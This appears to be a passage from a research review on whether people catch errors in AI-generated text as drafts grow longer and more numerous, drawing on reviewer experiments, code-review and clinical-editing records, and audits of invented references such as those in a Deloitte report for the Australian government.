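In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 ChatGPT answers to questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess reasoning. One question presents a statement about free speech and asks whether a certain assumption is necessary for the statement to be true. Each answer analysed the problem step by step and ended with a yes or no. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the analysis but made the conclusion wrong.

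Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers divided the answers into three groups by length and used a statistical model to estimate how often people judged the answers in each group correctly. The last column gives d′, which measures how well people tell faulty texts from sound ones and is calculated from the two rates before it.

| Length of answer | Faulty answers rejected (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
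|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 21% | 0.3 |

People did slightly better on the long answers than on the short ones, so they did not simply miss more errors as length increased. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", which they had predicted from earlier research on AI help with note-taking. But the estimates are very imprecise. The intervals for short and long answers overlap almost entirely, and the interval for medium answers overlaps with both. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the model accounted for differences between questions but not between participants.

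A bigger problem is that each answer had only one length. The seven faulty answers were spread over three length groups, an average of just over two per group, so one easy question could have produced most of the advantage for medium answers. Friedman and colleagues argue that their model accounts for differences in difficulty. The model can widen the intervals to allow for these differences, but if the faulty answers of medium length happened to be about easier problems, no model could separate that from an effect of length. The researchers recommend a follow-up with answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

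When answers were short, participants rejected correct ones about as often as faulty ones, so they apparently could not tell them apart. Length can't explain this, because the conclusion and the reasoning it contradicted were only a few lines apart. Some participants did notice the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others may have accepted a faulty answer because nearly all of it was sound.

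The researchers also didn't separate length from reading time, so the experiment can't test whether people find less in longer text when they spend the same time per page. It also provides very little evidence about long documents, because even the longest answer takes only about 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A 50-page report with 500 words per page is more than 160 times as long. Its readers may tire, skip pages or forget by page 40 what they read on page 4, which can't happen with a single paragraph.

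### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared explanations of different lengths for the same questions. They took language models' answers to several hundred questions, had the models write explanations at several lengths, and showed different versions to different people. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. In this part of the study, 179 people each saw 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be correct.

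Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging them. The researchers measured judgement by how often a participant gave a higher estimate to a correct answer than to a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions, and there was moderate statistical evidence that length made no difference. A reviewer who became more trusting in this way would miss more errors in longer texts, but would also raise fewer false alarms.

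However, these participants had almost no ability to judge the answers to begin with, so longer explanations could hardly have reduced it. Most knew little about the subjects, and those who judged answers to trivia questions were told not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice parts, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A specialist might react differently, because a longer explanation gives someone who knows the subject more chances to notice a mistake.

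*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers with and without an explanation. When the model's answer was right, an explanation made participants more likely to answer correctly. When the model's answer was wrong, an explanation made them less likely to answer correctly. If that explanation came without sources, they were correct only 17.2% of the time. In a follow-up questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had not followed the model's answer when it came without an explanation. One wrote that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete".

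The explanations had no significant effect on how long participants took, although they gave people more to read. This fits the claim that people spend less time on each page when there is more text, but the support is weak because participants without an explanation may have spent the time working out the answer themselves.

In both studies, people decided whether to believe one answer. But someone reviewing a report has to find any wrong statements among several hundred, and longer text could make that harder even if the reader's general level of trust stays the same.

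### Judging summaries of stories and books

Researchers who evaluate AI-generated summaries have worked with somewhat longer texts, mainly because they needed reliable scores for comparing models. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that used summaries averaging at least 150 words. Of these papers, 73% included no human evaluation of the long summaries, and 20 papers described such evaluation as difficult, slow or expensive.

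Krishna and colleagues then compared two ways of judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, typically a little over 200 words long. Under the usual method, three people each rated the summary as a whole. Under the alternative, three people judged each clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows how much people's scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

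| Summaries | One rating for the whole | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The ratings of whole story summaries came from an earlier study with different readers, so the method may not explain all of the large difference in the first row. Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of judgements for the biomedical articles, where the improvement was smaller.

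Agreement on a score doesn't show that reviewers found the errors. For example, two people who each mark three clauses of a 30-clause summary as unsupported will both give it 90%, even if they have no marked clause in common. Judging clause by clause may well help people find more errors, since it stops them from skipping sentences, but this experiment didn't measure that.

Krishna and colleagues also found that judging a random half of the clauses produced nearly the same ranking of the summaries as judging all of them. Sampling therefore saves work for someone who wants to know which model is best, but a reviewer who has to remove the errors would miss all those in the half she skipped.

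Book-length sources make checking far slower. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels for pleasure, and asked them to check AI-generated summaries of those books. A program split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. For each claim, the reader decided whether it was faithful to the book and, where possible, quoted a passage as evidence. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, or five to six minutes per claim, not counting the time spent reading the novel.

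The summaries were short, at roughly 450 words each, and most of the work of checking them came from the length of the source. In a sample of 205 false claims, half could be refuted only by drawing inferences from what the book said. Readers also struggled to find quotations for claims about a novel's themes or style, and one said that the only accurate citation would be the whole book. In the search model, a long source raises κ, the mean time needed to find an error, even if the text under review is a single page. Limiting the length of AI-generated summaries therefore does not necessarily make them quick to check.

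Kim and colleagues can't say what share of the errors their readers found, because nobody knew how many there were. *LongNovel* (2026), in which two researchers labelled invented content in summaries of long novels, has the same limitation. The researchers agreed closely on every type of error, with scores from 0.82 to 1 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had deliberately kept to claims that were easy to verify, and they may sometimes have agreed because both missed the same mistake.

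### Accuracy over a session

Nobody seems to have tested volume by giving some reviewers, say, 20 drafts and others 200. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare people's early answers with their later ones. Two such studies from 2026, both on AI-generated text, found opposite results, and neither is strong.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked people to rate how likely short news texts were to be fake and how likely they were to be machine-written. Some texts were written by language models and some by humans. Accuracy in detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30, while accuracy in detecting AI authorship stayed at about 56%. Loth and colleagues suggest that judging content takes more mental effort than guessing who wrote it, and so suffers more from fatigue.

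But the 504 participants made only 2,438 judgements, an average of fewer than five each, so at most 116 of them can have reached the 21st text. The early figure therefore includes everyone, while the late one includes only the minority who chose to continue. If that minority was less accurate from the start, the average would fall even if no individual got worse. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory and leave an analysis that accounts for dropouts to later work.

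Participants who did get worse may have sped up towards the end, so the decline could come from spending less time on each text rather than from fading attention. Judgements about fake news that took longer than 34 seconds were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for quicker ones, though this difference may partly reflect more careful people taking more time.

In Tabach (2026), *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges' choices barely changed over a session. The 251 judges saw pairs of opinion pieces about remote work and chose the one "written by a human", although all the writers had access to the same chatbot. Some writers had seen a warning that an AI detector would scan their work, and the study tested whether this made their writing seem more human. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their session, 45.74% in the second and 46.03% in the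 last.

These judges were not looking for errors, and they made about eight choices each, so few had much chance to tire. The study also could not have detected a decline, even if the judges had lost all their ability to tell the pieces apart by the end. Their preference was only about four percentage points from an even split, and with some 670 choices in each third of the sessions, chance alone can easily produce a difference of five points between thirds. Tabach's result is therefore not evidence that reviewers stay alert through a long queue.

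Reviewers may also check more or less closely depending on what they have just seen. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". An obvious mistake on page 3 of a report might likewise make a reviewer read page 4 more carefully, but the interviews did not establish how long such an effect lasts.

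The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some visibly failed automatic checks, and some passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident in their work. Prose has no such checks, so someone reviewing many plausible drafts may get few signals to look harder.

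### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether people find a smaller share of the errors in a 40-page document than in a two-page one. An experiment to test this would need the same number of errors per page at every length. If researchers planted one error in each document, the longer ones would have fewer errors per page, and reviewers with a fixed amount of time would miss the error more often because they could check a smaller share of the text. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates this kind of limited checking without human readers.

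The researchers would also have to vary length and time per page separately. They could use documents of two, ten and 40 pages and give some reviewers one minute per page and others three.

| Pace | 2 pages | 10 pages | 40 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute per page | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 minutes per page | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |

If people detected a smaller share of errors in longer texts even with the same time per page, that would show that length itself makes them miss more. Comparing detection rates with more and less time per page would show how much rushing reduces detection. Another group would set its own pace, to show whether people spend less time on each page when there are more pages.

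Another group should read 20 separate two-page letters at the same pace, instead of a 40-page report. If these reviewers also did worse towards the end, fatigue would be the likely reason. If only the readers of the report did worse, the cause would have to be something about long documents, such as having to keep more of the text in mind.

To avoid the weakness in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, researchers should show each faulty page in a short document to some reviewers and in a long one to others, placing it sometimes near the beginning and sometimes near the end. Steyvers and colleagues similarly rotated their explanations among participants. Researchers would need to count contradictions between distant pages separately, because a two-page document cannot contain any. Reviewers would also have to mark the exact passages they thought were wrong, so that researchers could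 count false alarms.

The task needs errors that nobody can dispute. Lijo's financial briefs would work for human reviewers as well as AI ones, because each figure either matches the company's published accounts or doesn't, and a program can score the result. Researchers could combine many briefs into a long report, but this would leave out errors of reasoning and emphasis.

These experiments would also need to record how reviewers spend their time. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes how people checked long step-by-step reasoning from language models. Some began with the overall plan, while others went to the key assumptions or results. An average of three minutes per page could therefore include pages that nobody read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a related study that would record which checks people make, what evidence they get and why they stop. It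 would also include the time spent looking for evidence in the total, which matters when reviewers can find an error only by comparing the text with a source.

One planted error may affect whether reviewers find the others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this on AI systems reviewing scientific papers that each had four planted errors. The systems found an error 4.9 percentage points less often if the worst of the other three was blatant rather than merely clear, but this difference could be due to chance. Because every paper had four errors, the test could not show whether having other errors in the paper matters at all. It would be worth giving some human reviewers a version with fewer errors, since people might stop looking once they have found two or three.

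Keeping error rates realistic is the most expensive requirement. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 planted errors in each of the six groups in the table. With one error per 1,000 words and 500 words per page, that is 770 pages per group and about 154 hours of reading in all. This is affordable, since the readers in *FABLES* worked for around 286 hours and cost $5,200. However, 770 pages is only about 19 of the 40-page reports. If a different person read each one, a few unusually good or bad reviewers could distort the result, so each group would need more than 770 pages.

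If errors were ten times rarer, the same design would take about 1,540 hours. Researchers could cut that to about 257 hours by keeping only the shortest and longest documents and the faster pace. They could not then compare the two paces, but they would learn whether length makes people miss more errors when errors are as rare as they may be in good drafts.

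## Records of review at work when volume rises

Records of review can partly make up for the missing experiments on volume, because reviewers get more to read when their organisation starts producing more text with AI. Logs usually record how long a document was open, which words the reviewer changed, whether she commented and when she approved it. As with silent approvals, you can't tell from the log whether the document contained an error.

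Records of review at work measure what reviewers do, but not what share of errors they catch. It is also hard to tell why the numbers change, because nobody assigns workloads at random and an organisation that produces more text may also have switched to a better model.

The best records of review come from software development. Programmers usually submit changes to a program as a *pull request*, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are merged into the program. Platforms such as GitHub store each pull request with its author, size, comments and approvals. They also store later changes to the same code, which researchers can check for signs that reviewers missed an error. Hospitals rarely have comparable records for prose. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, few studies have compared AI drafts of real medical notes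 with the versions clinicians signed.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

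The company was then producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, which He et al. define as one with a human-written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests.

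Because the total tripled, these shares don't show how the counts changed. The table converts them to approximate counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times | – |
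| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the rise in volume. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The number of commented reviews per reviewer hardly changed while the workload doubled. Reviewers may have had time for a certain number of careful reviews and approved the rest with less scrutiny. Better code could also reduce the share of pull requests with comments, because reviewers would find less to criticise, but the first explanation seems more natural because the steady number of commented reviews would otherwise be a coincidence. The records can't confirm that scrutiny fell, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

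These records also can't show whether reviewers spent less time on each line, because He and colleagues didn't measure reading time. They did measure the time from a pull request's first edit to its merge. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company apparently kept up by sending a smaller share of changes through this kind of review, not by reviewing faster. Most of those hours were probably spent waiting, though.

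Some of the decline in human review was deliberate. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. Other companies might have hired more reviewers or accepted delays instead.

### Signs of escaped errors

As human review declined, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Programmers often reverse a change when it causes trouble, and the share of pull requests that did this fell slightly. If human review had been stopping many serious defects, one would expect more of them to get through as it declined.

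In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, and the difference between these two increases could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem to have been busier in general after using AI, without spending a larger share of their effort on repairs.

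This is evidence against the view that losing human comments did serious damage. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or many of the human comments may not have been preventing failures. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites research in which 75% of the defects reviewers found made code harder to develop further but did not stop it from working. If reviewers miss more defects of that kind, the company may not notice for years.

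The quality measures are also coarse. People reverse a change only if they notice the problem and undoing the change is the easiest fix. The share of changes that are reversed can also fall while the number of reversals rises. He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased reversals per developer 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times.

The measure of follow-up fixes has a different weakness. After 45.5% of pull requests, the same developer opened a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week. Fixes that common must often be unrelated to the earlier change, and He and colleagues could not check whether they touched the same files.

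However, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, considerably faster than pull requests as a whole. The additional fixes may have repaired old defects that developers previously had no time for, or new defects in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker. They identified fixes mainly from the titles of pull requests, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do, so part of the increase may come from fixes being easier to recognise.

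### Do reviewers wave AI-written code through?

Reviewers at this company gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as others. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments, were just as likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

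The extra comments are compatible with the overall decline in review. The comparison is between pull requests from the same month, so it leaves out anything that affects all of them equally. Reviewers with twice as much to do may comment less on everything, whoever wrote it. The company's records therefore suggest that review declined because of volume, not because reviewers particularly trusted AI-written code.

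The evidence from public software projects is less clear. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% and only AI reviews for another 23%. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

The apparent neglect of AI-written code in these numbers depends a lot on which projects are in the sample. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with pull requests from both AI systems and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In those projects, 29% of AI-written pull requests had no review at all, compared with 35% of human-written ones.

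The content of the comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Without these instructions and messages to other automated tools, Duma and colleagues' counts give 0.43 human comments per AI-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. The lower figure for AI-written pull requests contrasts with the 9% increase at the software company. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or author of the pull requests, so the difference may only be due to AI systems submitting smaller or easier changes. The remaining comments include remarks such as "thanks", so not all of them are criticisms.

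Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without a comment as unreviewed because they couldn't recognise silent approvals. People may have read many of the 61% before merging them. The researchers point out that their results don't prove that people oversee AI-written code less.

### Larger pull requests

Rahman and colleagues studied length rather than volume. They collected 330,343 pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. The odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request.

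If we assume that a file in a five-file pull request has a 20% chance of receiving a comment, the chance in a twenty-file pull request would be about 6%. Reviewers would comment on an average of about one file in either case. This resembles the pattern at the software company, where reviewers commented on about three pull requests a month regardless of how many arrived.

If reviewers leave a similar number of comments on a pull request with more files, they may be overlooking more errors, or many of the files may contain only routine edits, such as a changed name, that need no comment. To find out whether errors escaped, Rahman and colleagues checked the next pull request that changed each file. If it included a bug fix to that file, they counted the file as having had a *latent bug*, meaning one that the review had missed.

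Files near the end of the list had latent bugs slightly more often, with the rate rising from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. This is consistent with Fregnan's experiment, in which reviewers found fewer defects in the last file than in the first. However, only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes file position with pull request size. Alphabetical order may also place certain kinds of file first.

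Smaller pull requests did not always have fewer latent bugs. More than 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files had latent bugs, compared with 35% in those with ten files and over 59% in those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context to judge whether a change is right, while very large ones overwhelm them. They warn against treating ten files as an ideal size. The lower rate at ten files could also come from the kinds of change that typically involve about that many files, since the researchers did not adjust for the code's complexity or how often people changed it.

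The definition of a latent bug is a larger problem. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in programmers' descriptions of their changes. Two people checked a sample and agreed with nearly all of these labels, but their check does not show that the bug was in the file when the reviewer saw it. The bug may have been older than the reviewed change or added later. The method marks 57% of files as having a latent bug, which seems too high to be a measure of what reviewers missed.

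Files with latent bugs had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment than other files in pull requests of the same size, so a comment was not a sign that a file was safe. Reviewers may have recognised the risky files without finding everything wrong with them.

### An estimate of how much doctors would edit

The prose study with the most data, from Dartmouth, drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The researchers estimated the editing rather than watching doctors do it, although Dartmouth's announcement makes it sound as though they had watched, by warning that mistakes in AI drafts can take up doctors' time. The hospital did not allow the use of their models on live messages, and the announcement leaves measuring the actual editing time to future work.

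*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from 2020 to 2024 in which clinicians wrote the replies. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of them. For the tests, they had language models draft answers to up to 300 messages at a time and compared the drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages. Clinicians had sent some of these replies, and the researchers paid other clinicians to write the rest without the usual time pressure.

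Another language model compared each draft with the clinician's reply. The researchers assumed that the clinician would have to add any sentence in the reply that had no matching content in the draft, and delete anything in the draft that matched nothing in the reply. By this measure, the best models would reduce a clinician's editing by 25% to 26%.

Another clinician's reply would have been no better as a draft than the AI's. When the researchers compared different clinicians' replies to the same 40 messages, they estimated that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another's would save only 24% of the editing. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects differences in what clinicians choose to say, not errors. Some differences matter medically, however. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested changing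 her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

The estimate also assumes that a clinician would edit the draft until it matched the reply she would have written herself. But in Biro's experiment, many physicians sent faulty drafts unchanged. The Dartmouth study measures how much drafts differ from what clinicians would write. It can't show how much of that difference a busy clinician would edit out, or how this would change with more messages to answer.

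### Timing replies to patients

Smaller studies have timed clinicians at work. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* analysed 10,679 replies. In two groups of physicians who received AI drafts, the median reading time rose from about 25 seconds to between 31 and 32 seconds. In a third group without drafts, it rose only from 21 to 23 seconds. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the physicians with drafts sent significantly longer replies but did not spend significantly more or less time replying.

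An extra six seconds is enough to read about 24 words at 240 words a minute. The clinicians' own replies in the Dartmouth study averaged about 55 words, and AI drafts are generally longer than what clinicians write. Physicians therefore may not have read every draft in full before replying. But they may have finished reading while they edited, or ignored drafts they didn't want. In another hospital study, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available, ranging from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists in primary care.

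Of these studies, only *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* breaks the times down by length. It reports how long clinicians took to act after opening a message and how long they then spent on the reply. All figures are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

| Length | Time before acting | Time spent on the reply | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 56 seconds | 43 seconds | 117 seconds |
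| Middle | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Long | 55 seconds | 145 seconds | 198 seconds |

Clinicians took about 55 seconds to act whether replies were long or short, so they spent less time per word on the long ones at this stage. After that, they spent more than three times as long on long replies as on short ones. Long replies took 1.7 times as long in total, so clinicians spent less time per word on these overall if the long replies had more than 1.7 times as many words.

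These times are weak evidence that reviewers give each page less time when there is more to read. A reply may be long because the clinician spent a long time adding to it, and patients with complicated problems may need a longer reply and more thought. Nobody counted the errors in these drafts, so the times can't test the other claim, that people find fewer errors even with the same time per page.

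Using a draft made little difference to the total time. Clinicians who started from a blank reply took a median of 157 seconds, compared with 153 for those who kept at least a tenth of the draft. Those who started from a blank reply began sooner but spent longer writing. Drafts seem to have replaced some of the writing with reading and checking, so they may not let staff answer more messages.

### Editing notes of visits

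Software that drafts consultation notes also leaves a record of what clinicians change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives the software company's figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 14.9% of the notes without any edits. The average share of words changed by each physician ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The amount of editing depends heavily on the kind of work, so the gap between 1.9% and 69.3% doesn't necessarily mean that the first physician was careless and the second thorough. The median was about 8% in family practice and 34% among ear, nose and throat specialists. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also edit for reasons other than accuracy, such as billing, legal protection and the conventions of their specialty. The most important correction in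 a note may also be a single word, such as changing "left" to "right".

The kind of edit can be more informative than the amount. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted only 2,274. The median note gained 50 words and lost none. Reviewers at work evidently fill gaps in drafts, at least when they have just seen the patient. However, some additions may have been findings that nobody mentioned aloud, so the software could not have captured them. Anything the doctors forgot to add is also missing from the record.

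Physicians also appear to edit faster later in the day. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of 68 visits to an orthopaedic office, they took an average of 66 seconds to edit an AI-drafted note in the morning and 45 seconds in the afternoon. The time they took to produce a note themselves fell much less, from 85 seconds to 78, so simpler afternoon visits are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Tired physicians may have checked the drafts less carefully, or they may have become quicker with practice during the day. To tell which, someone would have to check the signed notes against recordings of the visits and count the remaining errors.

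## Audits and case reports of errors that reached readers

Checking texts after publication is the most direct way to find out what escapes review. This takes too long for most kinds of error, but a computer can check whether millions of cited works exist. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers to estimate how many of the cited works language models had invented.

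### Estimating how many references are invented

The papers came from four online collections. Three (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds articles from peer-reviewed journals. A program searched for the cited titles in two large databases of academic works and found 95.1% of them. The researchers then removed items that were not academic works and corrected titles the program had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

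A title that still had no match could be real, because databases miss some works and formatting can garble titles. These problems predate chatbots, and the share of unmatched references stayed fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as invented. For example, if ten references in 1,000 had no match in 2022 and 14 in 1,000 had none in 2025, they would estimate that four of the 14 were invented, but the method would not identify which four.

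By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. That came to about 12,700 invented references in one month. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimate 146,932 for all of 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of the papers.

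The estimate would be too high if authors had started citing more obscure works for reasons unrelated to AI. However, papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which suggests that language models caused much of the increase. The estimate may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. They found that nonexistent works increasingly have entries there because other papers cite them. A reviewer who looks up an invented title may therefore find it listed, and would have to open the work itself to be sure it exists.

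### What moderators and referees let through

arXiv's moderators screen papers before they appear on the site. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 rejected ones and estimate that 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in journals, where 85.3% of the invented references were still present.

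These figures are not detection rates, because nobody asked the moderators to verify every reference, and journals don't usually ask referees to either. Rejected papers had about 4.5 times as many invented references as accepted ones, but moderators may have rejected them for other faults. Some invented references may have disappeared before publication only because the author cut a paragraph. In the experiments with planted errors, referees found about 30% of major errors, but these were mostly flaws in the research, which referees are supposed to look for.

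The 85.3% also leaves out preprints that never reached a journal. If referees rejected some papers because of their references, journals stop more invented references than the figure suggests. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University in which 37.2 in 10,000 medical preprints had an invented reference, compared with 16.4 in 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. This comparison seems more favourable to journals, but the preprints and articles were different papers, and journals may simply publish more careful authors. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same papers.

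### What a spot check can find

Zhao and colleagues found that most arXiv papers with invented references are largely sound and contain only a few of them, rather than being the work of careless authors who let a chatbot write nearly everything. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points.

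Spot checks are much less useful when only a few of a paper's references are invented. If one of 40 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of checking it, and would have to look up 20 to have an even chance. If half were invented, five checks would expose at least one 98% of the time.

A spot check can show that a text is not mostly fiction, but not that it is free of errors. If one paper in ten has a single invented reference among 40, and a reviewer checks five references in a paper and finds them all sound, the chance that the paper has an invented one falls only from 10% to about 9%.

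Topaz and colleagues found that invented references were more concentrated in an audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. They identified 1,135 invented references in 619 papers, and 27 of those papers contained more than a third of them. Spot checks would probably catch most of the 27, but they would miss nearly all of the papers with only one or two invented references, which made up most of the rest.

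The Columbia team found about one invented reference in every 19,000, a far lower rate than Zhao and colleagues found. This may be partly because the team checked only references with a digital object identifier, a permanent code that publishers give to articles. Many invented references probably lack one. The team also classified each reference individually instead of estimating an excess. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% as invented.

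### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Audits can count the errors that reached readers, but they don't show how a particular text got past the people responsible for it. Documents about a report by the consulting firm Deloitte do, in unusual detail. The report, dated 4 July 2025, assessed the computer system that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. The corrected version has 237 pages, according to Torre News' *Deloitte caught filing $290k government report with AI errors* (2025).

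Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, staff used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the AI tool the draft citations and a full list of sources. All of them had received training that covered checking AI output against the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

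Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include a journalist's list of errors missed in a report. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited a journal article that apparently does not exist and gave the wrong title for a real one. The journalist alleged that the report also misused the real article's argument. Its summary of the court case contained errors too, and according to Paoli (2025), the report included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

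Deloitte's reviewers could have caught the invented books without knowing anything about welfare law. If the AI introduced them, as Deloitte says, the reviewers only needed to compare the footnotes with the original list of sources. Anyone who approved the text before the AI formatted the citations could not have seen these errors.

The department published the report without noticing the problem. Chris Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, found it because he knew the field. According to Cyber Daily, he noticed more than a dozen invented items attributed to his colleagues. The *Australian Financial Review* contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report. Deloitte then rechecked the documents and found further errors, so its staff could find them once they knew what to look for. It refunded more than A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract,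 according to CFO Dive, but stood by the report's findings and recommendations.

### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that Futurism describes as 64 pages long. Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI* reports that ten of the 15 books recommended on one page do not exist. Most people would not have noticed anything odd, because the invented books were credited to real authors. One was a climate novel under Isabel Allende's name.

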